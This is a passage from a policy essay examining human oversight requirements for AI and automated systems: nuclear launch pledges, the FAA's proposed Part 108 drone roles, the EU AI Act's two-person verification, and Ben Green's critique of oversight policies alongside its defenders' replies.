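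Congress considered a stricter rule in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. In September, the watchdog group POGO (2026) reported that the House had passed its own version and that the two chambers were about to negotiate a common text.

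### How many humans, and what they know

None of these commitments specifies how many people must make the decision, so one president deciding alone would meet them all. They also don't set a minimum time for the decision or specify what information the decision-maker must have. The resolution's preamble expresses concern that AI could shorten the time for action, but the operative paragraphs contain no request for more time.

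American military policy for conventional weapons defines a human as "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorize each target, and "on the loop" if the operator can only step in to stop the weapon. Nuclear-armed states have not agreed on a definition for nuclear operations, and the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major ones on how to put the principle of keeping humans in the loop into practice. Russia has opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them.

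One reason for the vagueness is that a government that published the exact number of people needed to authorize a launch, and how long they take, would help an enemy plan an attack. Another is that countries organize their forces differently, so a detailed rule might not have won 118 votes. But a promise this general is hard to enforce because few actions would clearly break it.

A false alarm in 1983 shows why a person in the loop needs information from outside the system. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning center, saw satellite alerts of five incoming American missiles but reported a malfunction. He explained years later that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. If AI combined satellite images, radar and intelligence into a single assessment, a future officer might have nothing left to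 compare it with, yet would still count as a human in the loop.

### Drones without a pilot in command

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is considering a more open break with tradition. Under Part 107, the current rules for small drones, each flight has a remote pilot in command, whose role is much like a captain's under section 91.3. This pilot normally flies one drone at a time and keeps it in sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, rules for routine flights beyond anyone's sight by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds.

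Part 108 would replace the individual pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety and security of the company's drone flights, including whether its staff are qualified and follow the rules. A flight coordinator would monitor particular flights where the operation needs it, and could order a drone to land or return. One coordinator might oversee several drones, and neither role would require a pilot's license.

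The FAA wants to hold the company responsible because of how these drones fly. Software follows the route and keeps the aircraft stable, while a person picks from a few simple commands and may have no way to steer by hand. Skill at the controls therefore adds little to safety, which depends more on how the manufacturer designed the aircraft and how the company maintains it, plans routes and trains people. There is also a commercial reason, since a licensed pilot for every drone would make many flights too expensive. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, sees large potential gains for deliveries, emergency response and infrastructure inspection.

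Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone supports the change. A "pilot in command" of 30 automated drones would have the responsibility of a captain but not the control. If a software fault made one drone crash, the company could blame the pilot, even though the pilot had been watching the other 29. Making the company and its supervisor responsible puts responsibility closer to the people who chose the software and the number of drones per coordinator.

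But the change also gives up an advantage of Section 91.3, which settles before takeoff who will make the decisions if a particular flight goes wrong. An operations supervisor may be asleep when a drone loses power over a school, and may never have heard of that flight. A flight coordinator, if there is one, can act but lacks a captain's broad authority. Without a coordinator, the drone follows software that engineers wrote months earlier. The FAA could also no longer threaten to suspend a pilot's license, though it could still fine people or withdraw the company's permission to fly.

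Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to these drones, except in certain areas, such as near airports. Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that Congress's audit office found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones. A helicopter pilot can usually radio another pilot, but may not know how to reach the flight coordinator of an approaching drone.

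As of December 3, 2026, the final rule had been under White House review since July 10. The FAA's legal deadline was December 7, and the agency could still change the roles before publishing the rule.

### The rules against the five conditions

In writing, the AI rules meet few of the five conditions for a real check. An organization can still meet a condition that its rules leave out, so the table shows only what the texts secure:

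| Rule | Who must act | Independent? | Own information? | Enough time? | Can refuse? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5) | Two people | Yes | Not required | Not required | Yes | Partly, since logs identify them |
| Companies' weight-access rules | Requester and at least one approver | Partly | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Resolution 80/23 | Humans, number not given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
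| Section 1638 | The president and those who carry out the order | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Proposed Part 108 | A supervisor and sometimes a coordinator | No second approval | Partly, from flight data | Depends on how many drones each person watches | Coordinator can intervene | Supervisor and company |

The comparison is a little unfair to Part 108, which follows the final-authority model and isn't meant to provide a second approval. It is also unfair to section 1638, because Air Force rules add the two-person requirements for missile crews that the statute leaves out. The UN resolution has no such detailed rules to supplement it.

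No rule in the table guarantees reviewers time, perhaps because that is the most burdensome condition to impose. Separate checks take a company some extra labor, but a minimum review period would delay every transaction, including the good ones. The EU's drafters openly worried about delay. Yet a right to refuse is of little use to a reviewer who has 18 seconds to decide. Lawmakers could address this by limiting how many decisions one person may review in an hour.

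### Green's case against human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice from the algorithms and often override good advice. He also argued that the policies can do harm by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and can blame that human when something goes wrong.

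Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The company kept its method secret, so Loomis couldn't examine it. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, partly because judges still had discretion and would receive written warnings about the program's limits. The court did not require evidence that judges can correct for a flawed score.

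Officials who have the power to overrule a computer may rarely use it, as happened in Poland. From 2014, a computer system there sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but records show that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, reported in 2019 that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and assumed that the computer was objective. These reasons make the low rate more worrying, because a real check requires enough time, freedom to disagree and a willingness to doubt the computer. The rate alone would be weak evidence of a problem, since the computer could have been right 99% of the time. The Polish government abandoned the system in 2019.

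Green's argument also applies to military AI. The Senate committee's bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. If the first provision reassures people enough to accept the second, it could lead to more decisions that nobody has time to judge. This is a suspicion, and the committee might have favored more autonomous weapons anyway.

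### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of oversight rules reply that a named person can deter misuse even if that person misses many mistakes. A police officer who wants to run a former partner's face through a database will hesitate if the log records the officer's name and a colleague has to confirm the match. The Associated Press found some evidence in 2016 that such records have consequences. Over three years, it counted more than 325 cases in which American police officers or staff who had misused confidential databases were fired, were suspended or resigned. The threat of being caught evidently didn't deter these people, and nobody knows how many others it deterred.

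Deterrence addresses only part of Green's criticism, because it works on people who know they are doing wrong, and Green is mostly concerned with honest officials who trust a bad recommendation. A log entry doesn't help a guard tell two similar faces apart. Still, Article 14(5) could be worth having just to deter deliberate misuse, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the matches are accurate.

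The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price took a middle position in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They pointed out that lawmakers add humans to automated systems for many reasons besides catching errors, such as slowing a process down, treating people with dignity or making sure someone is accountable. A person can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, a border officer who can't outperform the software may still listen to a traveler who explains that she has an identical twin. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which job the human has and give that person what it requires, neither of which the nuclear pledges do.

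Another reply is that human review can stay meaningful if a rule reserves only a few decisions for people. Article 14(5) covers one kind of system and applies only when that system reports a match. The nuclear commitments cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, which no government has made since 1945. Reserving so few decisions avoids approval fatigue, and usage records from Claude Code suggest that people look harder at decisions when they are fewer and larger. But a rare decision can still be rushed, since a president may have less than ten minutes to decide on a nuclear launch. Such a rule also leaves all other decisions to other safeguards, so Green's worry still applies if the rule makes people comfortable with automating the rest.

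Green and the defenders disagree less than they seem to. Green would keep people in decisions, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its overseers can do their job, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. Defenders who want the reserved decisions to receive real scrutiny have good reason to ask for the same evidence. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to describe their human oversight measures before they first use most high-risk systems, but it doesn't require them to show that the measures work.

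For face recognition, that evidence would be fairly easy to get. An organization could mix known false matches into the verifiers' ordinary work and count how many each verifier stops and how often both miss the same one. If two verifiers catch nearly all of them, Green's objection is much weaker for that system. If they confirm most of them, the organization would learn, before it turned away or arrested the wrong person, that the second signature was giving it false confidence.
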